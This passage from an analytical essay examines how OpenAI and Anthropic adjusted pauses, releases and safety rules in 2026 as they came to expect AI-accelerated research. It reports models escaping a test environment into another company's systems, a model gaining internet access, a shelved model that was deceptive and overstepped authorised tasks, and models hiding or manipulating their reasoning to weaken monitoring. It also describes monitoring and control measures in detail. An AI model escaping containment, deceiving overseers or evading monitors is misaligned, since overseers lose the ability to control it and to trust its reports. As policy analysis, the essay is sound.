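The charge applies more to some measures than to others. Mandatory testing and strong security cost a small developer a larger share of its budget, although a computing threshold would exempt the smallest. Restrictions on releasing powerful models might hurt developers of open models most. The waiting period most burdens the company with the strongest model and the most automated research, and Anthropic was a leading candidate for that position in November 2026. A government that took both Amodei's warning and Sacks's suspicion seriously could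 impose the waiting period and pay for the testing itself.

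## Whether company strategies changed as expectations changed in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came to expect faster progress, with AI doing a growing share of the research behind it. Over the same period, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model, while both companies kept releasing others. These decisions are a rough test of how much their earlier plans relied on slower progress.

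Beliefs changed more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In November 2025, OpenAI described two schools of thought about the speed of AI progress without choosing between them. By September 2026, its chief scientist had in effect sided with the one that expected faster progress. Anthropic's leaders had been forecasting very fast progress to Congress since 2023, so in 2026 they mostly gained more evidence from inside their own company.

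Neither company began to expect discontinuous progress in the strict sense, so the assumption most at risk in the case for iterative deployment was that people have time to act on what they learn from each model.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. In another, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the research directions and judge the results. In the last, AI systems design and build their own successors, and AI progresses as fast as the supply of computing power allows.

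Favaro and Clark thought progress was unlikely to stall, because no ability they could measure had stopped improving. They thought the evidence pointed to the future in which people still choose the directions. The work people still did would then limit the overall speed. If people do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the whole process can't run more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. Anthropic had already run into this limit by May, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase and human review had become a bottleneck.

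Whether AI could build its successors alone depends largely on its research judgement, for which there was less evidence. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour that sent a working session off course. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

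The researcher could have done better at these moments, so the comparison favored the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models were getting good at spotting poor decisions, which is easier than consistently making good ones.

In one of the essay's experiments, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. But this experiment had a similar limit, since people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

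In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code is evidence of a helpful technology, not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote of a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days before it published the essay, so it had an obvious interest in appearing close to a major breakthrough.

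Giansiracusa's objection works well against the coding figures. Favaro and Clark themselves warned that lines of code overstate productivity because they measure quantity, not quality. The objection is weaker against the evidence that outsiders gathered at Anthropic later in the year.

### Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*

OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on 6 September. He wrote that internal results had led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He thought the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three years.

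According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also reported that its researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours to help colleagues with technical problems, because agents now handled most of those problems. But more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning to agents.

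Pachocki's essay weakens OpenAI's earlier argument that lessons carry over when progress is continuous. He described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as models grow more capable. His best example is a safety method that had worked. OpenAI had avoided training its reasoning models on how their written-out reasoning looks, so that they would have less incentive to hide anything there. Its staff could read the reasoning to see what a model was doing.

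By September, OpenAI's tests indicated that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. The method weakened over several generations of models, without a sudden jump, much as critics of iterative deployment had feared.

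Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until developers had common safety standards.

### How much progress had sped up

The two essays relied on what companies reported about themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed outside check. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results for released and unreleased models, its training compute and its staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

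METR's central estimate is a doubling of the pace, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of this, though it disclosed where its conclusions depended on material it couldn't publish.

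The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz noted that Ryan Greenblatt, whose time horizon estimates are among the more careful ones, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also noted that the public record alone could be read as showing a one-time jump with Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Only Anthropic's unreleased models made that reading hard to defend. A government or rival watching only public releases could have missed the acceleration.

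A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, went through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. Overall progress combines larger training runs with better software. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's range is two to three times.
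2. Better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure was ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain from AI at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to the other estimate. But people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, and the comparison depends on a long chain of assumptions.

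The most questionable assumption is that computing power for experiments stays fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. In the model he borrowed from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" is what researchers use for experiments. A speedup of 2.5 times then takes about 5.3 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much if compute grows by the same factor. After accounting for growth in compute, Tadepalli estimated AI's share of the acceleration at below 50%.

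METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right that experiments account for much of the speedup, a government can slow it by limiting the chips companies use for research, which is easier than limiting how clever their agents are.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, doubted that the acceleration would soon lead to an intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These estimates were sceptical for that month, but 20% is still above the 13% at which the company in the earlier worked example should have held its model back, so a company that agreed with Erdil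 could still have good reason to prepare for the faster outcome.

### The decisions and their stated triggers

OpenAI's first slowdown began with test results. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, and no earlier model had exceeded the second-highest, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. OpenAI halted work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls.

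Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited Astra's results and a July incident in which other models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. It added that rapid progress in its own research had made better safeguards more urgent.

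| Date in 2026 | Decision | Trigger the company stated | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI halts some work on Astra | Tests could not rule out critical cyber ability | Measured capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning and keeps its largest run on hold | The July incident and Astra's test results | Incident and measured capability |
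| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Incident |
| 28 September (date of reports) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | The model fell short of company standards on alignment | Alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | None, since these were regular releases | |
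| 10 November | Anthropic finds that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Forecast |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | None, a regular release | |
| 18 November | Google DeepMind releases Gemini 4 Neon | None, a regular release | |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes new rules for training, internal use and release | The July incident and what followed from it | Incident |

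Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, citing a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks than OpenAI was willing to accept.

Each time OpenAI stopped work or held a model back, it cited a model's past behavior or test results. Anthropic's finding was the only decision in the table based on a forecast, and it did not stop any work or release.

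OpenAI would probably have paused in August even if it had expected slow progress. An escape from a test environment calls for repairs however fast AI is advancing, and the framework had attached strict requirements to the critical level since 2023. The forecast may have affected how widely OpenAI slowed down, because the company also cited "upcoming model progress" when explaining why it needed a broader approach. If the company's strategy had depended on slower progress, one would expect the forecast to have played a larger role.

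In mid-August, OpenAI and Anthropic both expected rapid progress but made different decisions, because they differed in how far they trusted their own safeguards. Both had recently dealt with models that gained unauthorised access during tests, though Anthropic's had been given internet access by accident and so had not needed to escape. OpenAI paused, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

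### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's finding deserves more attention than it received, because fast progress calls for triggers based on forecasts. Benchmarks measure finished models, so a faster trend appears in them only after the research behind it is over. Under Anthropic's policy, an expected doubling of the pace counts as well as an observed one, which avoids this delay.

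Anthropic's stock market filings show it moving gradually towards the decision. In the first version, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

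METR had calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of the required two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 was too wide for measurement alone to settle the question, so it was sensible to allow a forecast to settle it.

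Investors, regulators and other outsiders can tell that Anthropic expects something important soon, but they can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing them.

Anthropic plans to respond mostly by monitoring more closely. It intends to record all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and harder internal attacks on its own safeguards. These are worthwhile precautions for a company whose AI does much of its research, and some would be expensive, but none involves a pause.

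The model card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the finding, concludes with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner is right that the two documents are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. But together they show that the finding had little to do with release. Anthropic released its strongest model, then announced that it expected progress to double, and nothing in that announcement related to the release.

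### Evidence that the companies learned

On one reading, iterative deployment worked in 2026 as its defenders had promised. OpenAI built more capable models, found unexpected faults while damage was still limited, stopped, and repaired them before going further. Altman made this claim in August, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment.

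The Astra case supports him on one point that had been in doubt. OpenAI's 2023 promise to change course if the risks grew had no trigger, but its safety framework did. The company acted when a model came near that trigger, which was a signpost in Dewar's terms. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the critical level and set out the stronger safeguards required for release. OpenAI released the model to the public later that month, so the trigger delayed the release and added conditions but did not prevent it.

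The safeguards also demand more than a company would need if it only wanted to look careful. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

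OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combined these changes into rules for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has gone online anyway, the job stops automatically, and a separate system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI learned from the July incident that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

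Two of the three stages come before any customer sees the model. This is a considerable change from OpenAI's earlier writing, which treated when to release as the main choice. It is also a change to hope for from a company that expects AI to do its research, because a model can then have its largest effects while it is still used only inside the company.

At least one new rule seems to have come from the forecast. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was entering a "new era" in which it should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The words "new era" link to Pachocki's essay. Ideally the documents would become safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that safety cases for AI would be hard to write, because new complexity emerges at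 each level of capability. That admission is in some tension with the hope that lessons carry smoothly from one model to the next, but it is a good reason for the rule.

OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards on site. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the August pause could be a guide for the future. She described pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay.

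These changes may matter less than they seem to, because the lessons of 2026 came largely from tests and internal use, not from public release. Fixes also kept coming late. OpenAI tightened its research environments after July and resumed training, but in September a model reached the internet again, which led to another pause and further rules. This way of working is tolerable while each failure is small, but nothing in these events guarantees that the next failure will be small.

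### Competition and the conditional pause

On the other reading, the companies slowed down only as far as competition allowed. Pachocki's essay is the best evidence for this. He called for slowdowns and international coordination, but he also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement "as we believe it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He thought OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but the company gave priority to self-improvement and to automating alignment research.

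He did not think researchers should collectively accelerate AI research greatly, but he thought the current path led there. Someone can consistently want everyone to slow down and still refuse to fall behind alone. He also argued that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI against dangerous AI built by others. He called this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness. The essay doesn't specify how a reader could tell when someone is using the argument that way.

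Anthropic's position has the same structure. Favaro and Clark thought slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They argued that a company pausing alone would change who was in front and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Verification is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

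In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz found a blunter version in the company's stock market filing. He read its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and noted its claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve this. Filings are supposed to tell investors about every serious risk, so such language is partly routine, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a company waiting for permission to stop.

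A conditional pause can leave a company's behaviour unchanged even when its forecast changes a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 10 and a race at 4. Slowing down alone is worth 0, and continuing while the other slows is worth 7. If each can verify what the other does, both slow down, because 10 is better than 7. Without verification, both race because each fears slowing down alone.

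Now suppose both companies come to expect self-reinforcing progress, and the value of racing falls from 4 to 1. The gain from an agreement over racing then rises from 6 to 9. But racing is still better than losing, which is worth 0, so neither company will slow down alone. Their leaders may be sincere when they write alarming essays and ask governments for help, yet continue to race. The forecast alone would stop them only if racing came to look worse than losing.

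On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei's plan for legislation in November likewise called for the government to require every frontier developer to take steps that Anthropic would not take alone.

It doesn't fit OpenAI's pauses, which no rival matched and no government required. One explanation is that short pauses don't set a company back much. The two that OpenAI reported lasted about 25 days in all. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would have been about 15% shorter than without the pauses. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so the actual loss was presumably smaller. In November the testing firm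 Artificial Analysis still ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra must have been a bigger sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up a flagship release shortly before it was due. But the company may also have benefited. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety organisation Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without the August pause. Customers might also have objected to a deceptive model. The decision could have been good for both safety and business, so it is poor evidence of which mattered more.

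These episodes refute the strongest version of the competitive argument, that a leading company can't slow down at all unless its rivals do. They provide much less evidence about whether a company could sustain a long pause. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*) that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge, and called on governments to stop companies from developing superhuman autonomous systems. Freedman expected the length of any pause to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

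The November releases suggest that market pressure was at least partly driving release decisions. All three leading developers released new models within about ten days of one another, and Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. Trager had argued that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes, so a rapid series isn't necessarily reckless. But Google DeepMind's pace left about two weeks to learn from each model, the same length as OpenAI's August pause.

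A company could settle much of the argument by stopping a training run because of what it expected the next model to do, before any incident or test result forced it to, and by staying stopped while its rivals continued. No company did both. Anthropic came closest to the first in November, when it acted on a forecast, and OpenAI came closest to the second in August, when it paused alone.
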